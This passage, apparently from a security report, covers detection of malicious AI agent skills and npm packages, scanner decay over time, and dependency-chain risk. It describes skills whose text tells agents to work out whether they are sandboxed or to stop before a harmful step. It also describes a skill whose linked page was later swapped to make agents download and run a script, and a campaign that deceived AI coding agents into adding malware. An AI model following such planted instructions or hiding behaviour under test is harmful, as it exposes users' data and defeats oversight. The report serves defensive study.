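The main test used the SkillJect benchmark, with 150 malicious skills in three forms: the original, a version rewritten to evade scanners, and a packed version. SkillDetonate detected 97% of them. It raised 3 false alarms on 150 harmless samples (2%), but that rate is uncertain because the samples were 50 skills in three forms.

The team also tested SkillDetonate on VulMask, which, according to *The Devil Wears Markdown*, makes malicious code look like an ordinary security flaw. SkillDetonate caught 89.3% of the VulMask versions, lowering its average across all four forms to 94.8%. This result matters because other researchers developed VulMask, and SkillDetonate was not designed for it.

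The 622 real malicious skills are a harder test. The table compares SkillDetonate with Cisco's scanner and the LLM agent from the same team's evasion tests.

| Share of real malicious skills detected | Original | Rewritten | Packed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 98.6% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| LLM agent | 84.1% | 79.4% | 56.6% |
| SkillDetonate | 87.6% | 83.8% | 90.5% |

SkillDetonate detected 87% of malicious skills on average, and disguising the skills made little difference. Cisco's scanner missed far fewer of the undisguised originals than SkillDetonate did, so a marketplace that replaced its static scanner with a sandbox would catch fewer undisguised attacks.

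The 87% detection rate also leaves out some difficult cases. The team started with *MalSkillBench*'s 703 public samples and kept only those whose harm it could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81 excluded samples, its detection rate across all 703 would have been about 78%. The SkillJect test also excluded attacks that work by deceiving the user.

SkillDetonate flagged none of the harmless packed skills, while Cisco's scanner flagged 30% and the LLM agent flagged 38%. An unpacking routine looks suspicious to a tool that reads the code, but SkillDetonate runs it, and a harmless skill does nothing forbidden when it runs.

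SkillDetonate is slower than Cisco's scanner, taking about 153 seconds per skill compared with 21. At 500 submissions a day, one machine could still keep up, since testing them would take a little over 21 hours. If the 2% false-alarm rate held, reviewers would have about ten false alarms to check each day, compared with about 117 from the Sentry scanner. Testing an existing marketplace of 100,000 skills would take one machine about 177 days, or a hundred machines less than two.

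*The Devil Wears Markdown* offers separate evidence that test runs help. Its system uses LLM agents to weigh the evidence about a skill, and the team varied what evidence they received. On 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, the results were:

| Evidence given to the LLM agents | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents | 26 | 21 |
| Contents and static findings | 52 | 3 |
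| Contents and sandbox records | 17 | 5 |
| All three | 12 | 5 |

Sandbox records reduced both missed malicious code and false alarms. Static findings alone made the system flag too little, but they helped when combined with sandbox records. Some false alarms remained. In one case, the system flagged a harmless research skill because of a documented installation command and a secret key the skill needed to work, even though the evidence from the test run had scored below the threshold for "malicious".

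### What a test run can miss

In most cases where SkillDetonate missed a real malicious skill, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was no harmful action to record. A cautious agent that declines a dangerous instruction in the sandbox can therefore make the skill look safe to a user whose own agent is less careful.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* tells the sandboxed agent to skip dangerous actions and record them, then counts a skipped action as evidence if it can trace the instruction back to the skill's files. This recovers some of the evidence SkillDetonate would lose when an agent refuses, but only if the agent recognises the danger. An instruction worded as routine company policy, like the one in Trail of Bits' fourth skill, might get past it.

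The sandbox also missed some attacks because the skill needed an account, a secret key or a server that was no longer running, and without it the attack failed silently. A few skills exceeded the 900-second limit. Ji and colleagues reasonably regard these as engineering problems rather than design flaws, but a marketplace would have to solve them for a constantly changing catalogue.

Deliberate delay is harder to deal with. A 15-minute test will not expose a payload that waits two days, and attackers do use delays, as in the second stage of the SANDWORM_MODE worm. Malware can also check for signs of a test environment and do nothing harmful if it finds them. In a skill, the attacker can also use the text to ask the agent to work out whether it is in a sandbox, or to try to persuade it to stop before the harmful step.

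Ji and colleagues suggest more realistic sandboxes, imitation online services, repeated runs with different prompts, and a specially trained agent that follows every instruction it finds. Repetition helps when the outcome depends on chance. If the agent carries out a malicious instruction in half of all runs, four independent runs will all miss it about 6% of the time. But if the skill is written to act only after a certain date, repeated runs before then will all miss it.

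Neither team's published results include an attacker who adapts to the sandbox. The rewritten skills in the SkillDetonate tests were tuned to evade Cisco's scanner, and VulMask wasn't tuned against SkillDetonate. The 97% and 87% therefore measure resistance to disguises meant for other tools. An attacker who could test skills against SkillDetonate would have little reason to keep changing the skills' appearance, and would probably look for conditions under which the sandboxed agent never reaches the harmful step. Ji and colleagues do not expect any sandbox to rule this out, and describe the aim as reducing the problem rather than solving it.

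## Why does a scanner get worse with time?

Cohen held that a defender can design a scheme to detect any particular virus, but he added in 1984 that an attacker can also write a virus to get around any particular scheme. He expected viruses and defences to evolve together. He thought they might coexist in a balance where each virus could damage only part of a system and each defence could stop only some viruses. But programs can change, so the balance would keep shifting, and he thought the outcome was clear only in the simplest cases.

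A scanner's miss rate can rise even if the scanner stays the same. Attackers may respond to it by testing and revising their code. Software in general also changes, so both harmless and malicious programs become less like the examples the scanner's makers used. And every new kind of attack exists for a while before anyone labels a sample of it.

### When the data stop matching

Concept drift occurs when the data a classifier scans stops resembling its training data. For example, a classifier may learn that long stretches of encoded text are a sign of malware. If attackers switch to short, plain scripts, that sign no longer helps detect their code.

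Changes in harmless software can also make a scanner worse. A classifier may treat a new system function as a sign of harmlessness because all the malware it learned from was written before the function existed. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark covering 12 years of Android malware, found long-term shifts in both malicious and harmless apps. These shifts made detectors less reliable and also caused problems for methods designed to adapt to them.

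Drift can be sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring, according to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026). The most common way to detect it is to watch the classifier's error rate, but that requires knowing which verdicts were wrong, and for malware this information usually arrives late.

### How older tests hid the decline

Researchers often tested classifiers by mixing samples from several years and splitting them at random into training and test sets. A classifier could then be trained on a 2016 sample and tested on a close relative from 2015, whereas a scanner in use can't be trained on samples from the future.

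*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this inflated the scores. It used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. With random splits, DREBIN, the Android classifier described earlier, had an F1 of 0.91. When it was trained only on 2014 apps and tested on apps from the next two years, its F1 was 0.58. The F1 of another classifier, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

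The team proposed three rules for a fair test. All training samples must be older than all test samples. The malicious and harmless samples must come from the same period, or the classifier may learn to detect a sample's age instead of whether it is malicious. The test must also contain a realistic share of malware.

They also proposed a measure of performance over time, called AUT (area under time). If *f*ₖ is the classifier's score in month *k* of *N* months, then

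AUT = [(*f*₁ + *f*₂)/2 + (*f*₂ + *f*₃)/2 + … + (*f*ₙ₋₁ + *f*ₙ)/2] / (*N* − 1), where *n* = *N*.

Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 over three months give an AUT of (0.75 + 0.45)/2, or 0.60. A perfect score every month would give an AUT of 1. The measure works with F1, recall or any similar score. A slow decline and an early collapse can produce the same AUT.

Average recall over the 24 test months, measured as AUT, was 0.48 for DREBIN and 0.20 for MaMaDroid, so DREBIN missed about half of the malware and MaMaDroid about four-fifths. These are old classifiers that nobody updated during the test, so the figures show the risk of leaving a scanner without updates and are not estimates for scanners in use today.

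### Malware that became simpler

A more recent test covers npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 11 tools on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 harmless packages. They kept each tool's settings fixed and compared its results on malware from different years.

| Tool | Malicious packages missed |
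|---|---|
| SAP, decision-tree version | 12.9% in 2021, 60.5% in 2023 |
| ProfMal | 9.6% in 2021, 34.1% in 2023 |
| Cerebro | 23.4% in 2022, 73.0% in 2024–25 |
| GENIE | between 27.8% and 96.2%, depending on the period |
| IntelGuard | under 9% from 2021 onward |
| Packj, static version | under 3% in every period |

SAP, ProfMal and Cerebro are trained classifiers, and all three got much worse. SAP was trained on only 102 samples, so its decline may be weak evidence about classifiers with more training data. GENIE uses hand-written queries, and its results depended on whether the period's attacks happened to match them.

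The average number of calls to sensitive system functions fell from 12.5 per malicious package in 2021 to 6.8 in 2023, so the classifiers had less evidence to use. Guo and colleagues call this "concept convergence", because malware came to look more like harmless code, and they contrast it with concept drift. It is still drift by the usual definition, but the distinction is useful because it points to a different cause. The malware had not become more sophisticated, and they think attackers had little reason to hide, since npm does not scan packages before publication.

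The share of malicious packages that used any evasion technique fell from 37.8% in the years up to 2020 to 22.1% in 2024–25. Some of that fall may be an artefact, because well-hidden packages are less likely to end up in a collection of known malware.

Packj's static version, one of the two steady tools, flags any package that uses certain sensitive functions, which stay the same from year to year. It also flagged about 86% of the harmless packages, while IntelGuard, the other steady tool, flagged only 1.5% of them. IntelGuard gives a language model descriptions of similar known malware, drawn from more than 8,000 threat reports. If those reports covered packages in the test or their close relatives, IntelGuard had access to the kind of future information that Pendlebury and colleagues warn about, which would partly explain why its results stayed steady.

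Datadog's GuardDog also declined and then recovered, to a detection rate of 91.4%. Guo and colleagues credit the recovery to rule updates, but they ran the same set of rules on every year's malware, so their experiment can't establish that.

### What retraining restores and what it costs

The usual remedy is to label new samples and retrain. Labelling everything is expensive, so in active learning an expert labels only the samples the classifier is least certain about. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained DREBIN every month with different amounts of labelling. The last column is based on an estimate they cite that an average company could label 80 samples a day.

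| Samples labelled over two years | AUT for F1 | Days of labelling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.577 | 0 |
| 709 | 0.708 | 9 |
| 7,189 | 0.796 | 90 |
| 17,989 | 0.821 | 225 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.818 | 900 |

The first 709 labels restored more than half of the performance that complete labelling restored, and labels beyond about 18,000 brought no further improvement. Even with complete labelling, DREBIN scored well below the 0.91 it had reached on random splits, because each month's new malware arrives before anyone can label it.

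Active learning also misses malware that looks so ordinary that the classifier is confident it is harmless, because the classifier won't pick it out for an expert to check. Simple malware like the kind that spread on npm could easily be missed this way.

Retraining also takes computing time, and *MalGuard* (2025) notes that it takes a substantial amount for detectors built on large pre-trained models. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, tried to reduce this time by retraining only when the data had changed. One of their methods learns the normal range of past samples, then tracks the ratio of new samples outside that range to those inside it. A change in the ratio signals drift. The method can detect drift without labelled samples, although retraining still needs them. In 400 experiments comparing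 different approaches, retraining in response to such signals was only slightly less accurate than retraining on a fixed schedule, and it required far fewer retrained models.

Retraining a scanner may help only briefly. *DRIFT* (2026) studied detectors for the internet domain names that some malware generates to contact its operators. Models trained on 2023 data had low error rates at first but got worse within a year or two, so retraining once a year brought "at best, short-lived improvements". Domain names are probably easier to change than working code, so scanners that examine code may get worse more slowly.

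### The exposure window

A malicious package can do harm from the moment it is published until the registry removes it. This exposure window includes the time it takes someone to detect the package and the time the registry then takes to act. The number of downloads depends on both the length of the window and the package's popularity:

downloads during the window = downloads per hour × hours available.

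The MALFEX campaign is an example of a long window. One person probably ran it, publishing 12 npm packages from August 2023 onward, eight of them malicious, according to The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026). The malicious packages installed Windows programs that stole data or gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Three of the eight were still available on 7 October 2026.

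One of those three, function-flag, had been on npm since July 2024 and accounted for 37,419 of the 40,767 downloads. Clubic's *MALFEX* reports that neither function-flag nor a related package, function-color, had an advisory in OSV, a public database of security warnings. The advisory for the third covered only two of its four malicious versions. A tool that relied only on those advisories would have missed function-flag, function-color and the other two versions of the third package.

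The 40,767 downloads are not a count of victims, because automated systems download packages too and the malware worked only on Windows. The attacker was careless, naming the "Malfex team" and its owner in the description of function-flag. The case shows that even such an attacker can go unnoticed for a long time. It doesn't show that scanners had grown worse, because there is no record of how they classified these packages in 2024.

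A popular package can reach as many people in a few hours. TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Hulud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* reports that attackers published 639 malicious versions of 323 npm packages within one hour on 19 May 2026. One of the affected packages normally has about 10 million downloads a month, or about 14,000 an hour. If every download had fetched the malicious version, that version would have passed function-flag's total in under three hours. The true number was probably lower, because many projects install a specific older version.

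Official warnings can take days. Attackers took over the npm accounts behind two packages, simple-swizzle and color-convert, on 8 September 2025. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page shows that the public record for simple-swizzle appeared on 15 September and that color-convert's advisory was reviewed the same day. A scanner that waited for these records would have been a week late, though the malicious versions may have disappeared from npm much sooner.

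An attack can be over within a week. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) found that packages from the same campaign usually appear on PyPI, the public registry for Python, on the same day or within a few days. A rule written a week later may help with cleanup but will stop few of the original uploads. Removing a package from its registry also doesn't delete every copy. Guo and colleagues recovered 4,547 malicious versions from mirror sites after npm had taken them down.

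### A new variant against a new rule

Each version of function-flag fetched its payload from a different address. Changing the address is easy for an attacker and gets past any rule that blocks the previous one. To respond with a new rule, a defender has to find a sample, decide which part of it to match, check the rule against harmless software and distribute it.

Labelling a suspicious package can be quick, but checking false alarms day after day is harder to sustain. Guo and colleagues' experts reviewed 7,787 packages in about 287 hours of combined work, or roughly two minutes each, with tools pointing them to the relevant lines. PyPI introduced malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms, according to *One Detector Fits All*. PyPI's maintainers suggested they could spend 20 minutes a week reviewing false alarms. The detector in that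 study raised about 2.2 a day, which would leave 78 seconds for each.

Defenders have one large advantage because they can use the same rule on every package. Two of GuardDog's 22 rules produced more than 90% of its detections. One checks for abuse of the scripts that npm runs automatically during installation, and the other checks for suspicious links. An attacker who relies on an installation script can't avoid the first rule just by changing an address.

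Whether evading a rule takes less work than writing one depends on what the rule matches. When a rule matches a detail of one sample, attackers can make a new variant with less work than defenders need to write a new rule. Attackers may have to redesign the attack if the rule matches something that most attacks use, but such rules are harder to write without raising false alarms.

### Do language models favour the attacker?

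A language model can make new variants even easier to produce. In February 2026, the security company Socket described SANDWORM_MODE, a worm spread through at least 19 malicious npm packages. Its code includes a component for using a language model on the infected computer to rewrite the worm so that scanners won't recognise it. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) reports that this component was switched off in the packages Socket found. The component is evidence of what the attackers were planning, but it doesn't show how well the method works.

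Programs that rewrite themselves are much older than language models. Cohen's 1984 paper includes a virus that inserts random statements into each copy. A language model could make more varied and natural-looking changes, but that part of the worm would presumably work only on computers where the model was available.

Attackers can also use a model before they publish anything. Amazon said in August 2026 that generative AI is "already changing what malicious software packages look like" and warned that attackers were beginning to probe AI-based code systems (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*). A change in appearance should most affect scanners that judge code by how it looks, and should affect a rule about what happens during installation much less.

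Defenders gain from language models as well, but the gain depends on how they use them. IntelGuard and SocketAI ran on the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, in Guo and colleagues' test. IntelGuard, which supplied the model with examples of known malware, caught 93.8% of the malicious packages. SocketAI asked the model to judge the code alone and then to challenge its own conclusions, and caught only 44.4%. (The team had to rebuild SocketAI from its published description, so the original may do better.)

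Models can also speed up the work needed to write new rules. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to collect the code surrounding each suspicious line, and experts judged the result correct in 486 of 500 samples.

Attackers still have less work to do in one respect, because they rewrite only their own packages while a registry has to examine every upload. SocketAI took 146 seconds per package and GuardDog took 2.55. Guo and colleagues suggest that a registry could run GuardDog first and send only flagged packages to a language model. This would save time, but any malware that GuardDog missed would never reach the model.

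### Is it an arms race?

A simple model helps to separate the possibilities. Suppose that each month a share *d* of the malware a scanner can catch gives way to forms it misses, and that updates allow it to catch a share *u* of what it was missing. If *m* is the miss rate, then

next month's miss rate = *m* + *d*(1 − *m*) − *um*.

The miss rate *m* settles at *d*/(*d* + *u*), which is 10% with invented values of 5% for *d* and 45% for *u*. If the updates then stop, it rises to about 74% after two years. If language models double only *d*, the miss rate settles at 18%, but if they also double *u*, it stays at 10%.

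Real miss rates are less smooth because attackers return to old methods. SAP improved somewhat in 2024–25 without being updated, because more attackers were abusing installation scripts and SAP happened to have a feature for that. GENIE's miss rate swung by 68 percentage points. The evidence is therefore consistent with a scanner getting worse unevenly when neglected, while regular updates can hold its miss rate steady, though above zero.

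"Arms race" describes attackers who test their code against scanners, and whoever built the rewriting component in SANDWORM_MODE, but it fits most npm malware poorly. About 80% of the malicious packages in Guo and colleagues' collection used no evasion technique, which suggests that their makers were not competing with scanners. That could change if npm began to block packages before publication, since attackers who now succeed without evasion would have a reason to adapt.

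## How do long chains of dependencies add to the misses?

The miss rates so far describe a scanner's chance of passing one malicious package or skill, but programmers rarely install just one package. Most packages on npm rely on others, which may rely on still others, and npm fetches all of them automatically. A direct dependency is a package that the program itself names, and a transitive dependency is one that is installed because another package needs it. A program's supply chain includes all this outside code, the tools that build it and the people who publish it.

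### What one installation brings in

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) reported that Express, a popular JavaScript framework for building websites, brought in 47 other packages. Anyone who installs Express has to trust all of them as much as Express. Each can run a script during installation with the user's permissions, and JavaScript gives every package in a program the privileges of the whole program. A package that only pads text with spaces can therefore read any file the program can read.

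The user also has to trust the maintainers, the people whose accounts can publish new versions. Many programs accept any new version within a stated range, so a version that a maintainer publishes tonight can be on users' computers tomorrow without anyone choosing it.

In 2018, installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. The number of direct dependencies had grown slowly, from 1.3 per package in 2011 to 2.8, but each new one brought its own dependencies. The 10,000 most popular packages relied on fewer maintainers, about 20 on average, though more than 600 of them relied on at least 100.

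The same links let some packages and people affect a very large number of other packages. Between 134,774 and 166,086 packages depended, directly or indirectly, on each of the five most relied-upon packages. Zimmermann and colleagues found 391 maintainers who could each affect more than 10,000 packages, and 20 accounts that together could reach more than half of npm.

npm has grown a great deal since then. It had 676,539 packages in April 2018 and 3,946,361 in September 2023, nearly six times as many, according to Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Original Sin of npm*. They examined about 1.08 million of these and found that 61.3% had at least one dependency. An earlier study they cite put the share at 81.3% in August 2015. That doesn't show that chains have become shorter, because the share says nothing about how many dependencies each package has, and the two studies selected packages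 differently.

Robinson and colleagues also found that 21.6% of the packages had a known vulnerability somewhere in their dependencies. Most vulnerabilities are mistakes rather than malware, but they show how far a problem in a shared package can spread. The seven most common vulnerabilities accounted for a quarter of all cases.

AI agents now choose and install packages too. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that the security company Bloom Security found agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine. The figures are Bloom Security's own and leave out transitive dependencies. Multiplying 70 by 79 would overstate the total, because many packages share the same dependencies.

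### How small chances add up

Suppose a program has *n* components. In a given year, each has a chance *q* of being compromised, and the scanner misses a compromise with probability *m*. The chance that one particular component has a missed compromise is then *qm*. If the components are independent, the formula for an attacker's repeated tries applies here too, with components in place of tries:

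chance of at least one missed compromise in a year = 1 − (1 − *qm*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a program has 1,000 components and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year, a scanner that misses 5% of compromised components leaves about a 4.9% chance per year that at least one gets through. With a 20% miss rate, that chance rises to about 18%.

| Components | No scanner | 20% miss rate | 5% miss rate |
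|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 7.7% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 18% | 4.9% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 63% | 22% |

When the result is small, it is close to *n* × *q* × *m*, so doubling the number of components raises it about as much as doubling the miss rate. If a program grows from 80 components to 1,000, the scanner's miss rate must fall from 20% to 1.6% to keep the program as safe as it was.

All these inputs are illustrative, and the 0.1% is the least certain. ITPro's *Shai-Hulud* reports that ChainDrop, a worm that spread through npm in August 2026, compromised 444 packages, or about 0.01% of the number on npm in 2023. One campaign is only part of a year's attacks, and attackers prefer popular packages, so the chance of compromise for a package that people use could be well above the average. The 5% miss rate may also be too low, because scanners do much worse against attackers who test their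 code against them first.

The assumption of independence is wrong. Suppose 100 maintainers each own ten of the 1,000 packages, and each maintainer's account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year. If the attacker puts the same payload in all ten packages, a scanner will probably catch all the copies or none. The yearly chance of a missed compromise then falls from 4.9% to 0.5%, but each miss lets in ten malicious packages instead of one, so the average number that get through in a year is unchanged.

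The 639 malicious versions published on 19 May 2026 all came from a single hijacked account. One security firm counted 317 packages with an identical payload in a 22-minute burst, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026). The formula would treat these as hundreds of independent compromises. Worms also violate the assumption of independence, because each stolen account makes the next theft more likely.

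Frequent updates also raise *q*, which depends on how many versions a program installs. If each release has a 0.01% chance of being malicious, a package with ten releases a year has about a 0.1% chance of at least one malicious release that year, and a package with 100 has about a 1% chance. A program that installs every release immediately is exposed to all of that risk. One that updates twice a year skips most releases but waits longer for security fixes. A program that updates many dependencies at once during a campaign may install several malicious versions.

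The formula is therefore a poor forecast for any particular program, but it shows why a miss rate that seems low for one package can be too high for a program that depends on a thousand.

### When the harm is outside the scanned files

The formula also assumes that the scanner examines the malicious part. In a long chain, that part can be somewhere the scanner never looks.

The files people install may differ from the public source code. xz Utils is a set of compression tools that nearly every Linux system includes. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for more than two years, became a co-maintainer, and put a backdoor into two releases in February and March 2024. The harmful code was in the public repository, disguised as test data, but the step that built it into the finished library appeared only in the release archives that Linux distributions used, so a scan of the public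 source alone would have missed that step.

The xz backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH doesn't need xz, but some Linux distributions had modified it to work with another component that loaded the xz library. An administrator could check OpenSSH's own code carefully and still run the backdoor, because it came in through a transitive dependency (a dependency of a dependency).

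Even a program built faithfully from clean source can be malicious if the tool that builds it is corrupt. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He used a compiler as his example:

1. Thompson changes the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the Unix login program. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the change.
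2. He adds a second change, so that the compiler inserts both changes whenever it compiles a new copy of itself.
3. He compiles this version once and then deletes both changes from the source.

The source of both programs is now clean, but every compiler built with the corrupted one inherits the changes and passes them on. No scan of the source can find them. A scan of the finished login program might, especially if the defender can compare it with a clean build, perhaps one made with an unrelated compiler.

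Malicious code can also be in a dependency of the package a programmer picks. In *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, Pezo (2026) describes a campaign called PromptMink, in which attackers published packages that offered real functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code themselves. These packages listed many popular dependencies, along with one or two malicious ones that stole secrets.

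This arrangement let the attackers recover easily from detection. In October 2025, npm removed one of the malicious packages, 12 days after researchers had first detected it. That same day, the attackers published the same code under a new name and released a new version of the harmless-looking package that pointed to the replacement. The harmless-looking package could keep building a reputation while they replaced the malicious one as often as necessary. Over seven months, the campaign used 60 packages and more than 300 versions.

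A scanner has a chance of catching such an attack only if it looks past the first layer and examines dependencies too, and it has to recognise the new package each time. On 28 February 2026, a code change co-written by Anthropic's Claude Opus brought the malware into an autonomous crypto-trading agent. Pezo argues that the campaign deceived AI coding agents more successfully than people. The evidence is thin, since the article describes only two cases of AI agents using the packages and doesn't measure how often people did.

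A package can also fetch its harmful part after the scan. In June 2026, the security firm AIR described a test in which it published a skill for designing web pages with Stitch, a Google tool. The skill included an instruction to install software by following the steps at a link AIR controlled. At first the link led to the genuine Stitch documentation, and every scanner AIR tried marked the skill safe. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for the agent to download and run a script (The Hacker News, 2026). The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

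AIR made the skill look trustworthy by getting it accepted into a popular GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars. It also bought an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers. The firm claims to have reached about 26,000 agents. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* points out that nobody has independently confirmed this and that AIR was about to launch its own marketplace. The skill's page on skills.sh shows 27,500 installs, which makes the claim plausible, but an install doesn't prove that the agent followed the altered page.

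The method matters more than the size of the audience. The scanners correctly classified the files they received. If a scanner had followed the link, it would have found only the harmless page there at the time. Rescanning the skill's own files later would not have helped either, because they hadn't changed.

### When an attacker has the maintainer's account

When an attacker steals a maintainer's account and publishes a harmful version of a package, the package keeps its name, history and millions of users, and nearly all its code is still harmless. Scanners that rely on reputation will tend to treat the new version as safe, and a scanner that reads code has to find one small harmful change in a large package that may already make network requests and read secrets for legitimate reasons.

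The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 automated this kind of theft. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access tokens, which are codes that let software log in without a password. If it found a token for npm, it released infected versions of other packages that the programmer could publish. Anyone who installed one of those versions could be infected too. The U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages.

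The worm has had several successors. In May 2026, the group behind it published its source code, which soon disappeared from GitHub, though other people had probably saved it by then. ChainDrop followed in August. It started with the GitHub account of one maintainer of keyv, a data storage library whose family of packages had about 127 million downloads a week. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that the affected packages by then had more than two billion installs a month in total. That figure measures the packages' popularity, not how many malicious copies people installed.

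An attacker who steals an important enough account can reach many programs without a worm. On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a package that programs use to make web requests. axios had more than 400 million downloads a month, according to Meenakshi S L and Raj (2026). About 174,000 other npm packages depended on it, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026).

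In the version Datadog examined, the attacker had not altered axios's own source code. The important change was one new dependency, named much like a well-known encryption package. Installing it downloaded a program meant to give the attacker remote control of the computer. A scanner that checked only axios's own code would have found nothing malicious.

The theft took about two weeks of preparation. According to the maintainer's account, quoted in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), the attackers pretended to be the founder of a real company and invited the maintainer to a convincing online workspace. They then held a video meeting with several apparent participants, where a message claimed that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. The supposed update gave the attackers control of the machine. The maintainer had turned on two-factor authentication, which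 normally requires a second proof of identity at login, but it didn't stop them.

An automated system linked to the project's GitHub repository had published the previous version of axios, but the malicious one came directly from the maintainer's account, which now had a different email address. A tool could have flagged the release by comparing the two versions' publishing records, without analyzing the code.

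That clue disappears if attackers also take over the automated system. In May 2026, they did this to TanStack, a group of JavaScript packages, and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that these versions carried valid provenance, a signed record of where and how software was built. The record was correct because TanStack's own system had built and published the packages, but it could not show that the code was safe.

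### Do more users mean more eyes?

A package that thousands of programs share also has thousands of users who might notice a problem. One of them may report a malicious version before most of the others install it, so a popular dependency could be safer than code that only one company writes and sees. The xz and axios cases give this objection some support.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the xz backdoor while running performance tests. He noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual, and he traced the delay to xz. He announced the backdoor on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first malicious release. Most stable Linux distributions had not yet adopted a malicious version.

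Because xz was open source, Freund could examine the files and publish what he found. But nobody had caught the backdoor by reviewing xz, even though many systems depended on it. If the backdoor had run a little faster, Freund might never have investigated it. The case is therefore weak evidence that someone will usually be checking open-source code for backdoors.

In the axios attack, Socket's automated scanner flagged the new dependency about six minutes after its malicious version appeared, according to Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*. That was 16 minutes before the first malicious version of axios itself appeared. Anyone whose system blocked packages that Socket flagged could have avoided the attack.

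Everyone else had to wait about three hours for npm to remove the malicious versions, because the people who noticed the attack could not stop it themselves. They reported it on the project's GitHub page, but the attacker used the stolen account to delete their reports. Another axios maintainer publicly warned users and contacted npm, but lacked the authority to revoke the stolen account's access. StepSecurity, a security company whose researcher had filed some of the deleted reports, also reported the packages to npm.

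Other recent attacks on established packages ended sooner. On 17 November 2026, PyPI quarantined a malicious version of Microsoft's Agent Framework after 31 minutes. The attackers still had access and published a second version two minutes later, which lasted about eight minutes. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimates that the two versions may have been downloaded around 150 times. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that in October, researchers detected a malicious version of a package from the AI company Tensorlake in about 11 minutes. That package had only about 12,000 downloads a week, so fast detection isn't limited to the most popular packages.

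function-flag, the npm package from the MALFEX campaign, went unnoticed for more than two years. PromptMink lasted for months even though researchers kept finding parts of it. Attacks that nobody has discovered are not counted in these times.

A long chain usually contains both closely watched packages and neglected ones. Suppose that 990 of a program's 1,000 components are watched so closely that only 1% of their compromises go unnoticed, while 50% go unnoticed in the other ten. If each component again has a 0.1% yearly chance of compromise, the overall chance of a missed one is about 1.5%. The extra attention helps a lot, since this is much lower than 4.9%. But the ten neglected packages make up only 1% of the total and account for about a third of the remaining risk. Attackers who can choose their targets would make that share larger.

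Using several scanners is another way to add checks, and it works best if they make different mistakes. The Next Web mentions research in which seven major skill scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of the items that any of them flagged. One scanner may therefore catch what another misses, although many of the disagreements could be false alarms. In AIR's test, using more scanners didn't help because they all judged only the submitted files.

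Defenders can also focus on the packages that matter most. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that checking every release of the 1,500 most relied-upon packages would cut the average number of unchecked packages behind an installation by a factor of ten. But checking just one new release of each of the 400 most popular packages would mean reading more than 100,000 changed lines of code.

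## Why can one miss do so much harm when an AI agent runs the code?

Once a malicious skill or package has passed the scanner, the harm it can do depends on what it can reach. On a computer that holds only spreadsheets, a malicious spreadsheet skill could steal only spreadsheets. If the agent also reads the user's mail and manages a company's servers, the same skill could do far more harm.

### What a skill inherits

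People give agents broad access because it makes them more useful. The security firm Koi (2026) notes that users connect their OpenClaw agents to email, WhatsApp, calendars and notes, and share financial details and health questions with them. Coding agents' access tends to be more technical. According to CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026), a typical coding setup connects to package registries, code repositories, stores of secret keys, and the machines that build and publish software automatically.

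| The agent can use | What the user wants | What a malicious skill could do |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Edit code, summarise documents | Copy, change or delete them |
| Passwords and keys | Log in to services | Let the attacker log in too |
| A command line | Install software, run tests | Install malware |
| Mail and messages | Sort and answer them | Impersonate the user, reset other passwords |
| Cloud accounts | Run a company's programs | Copy its databases or delete them |

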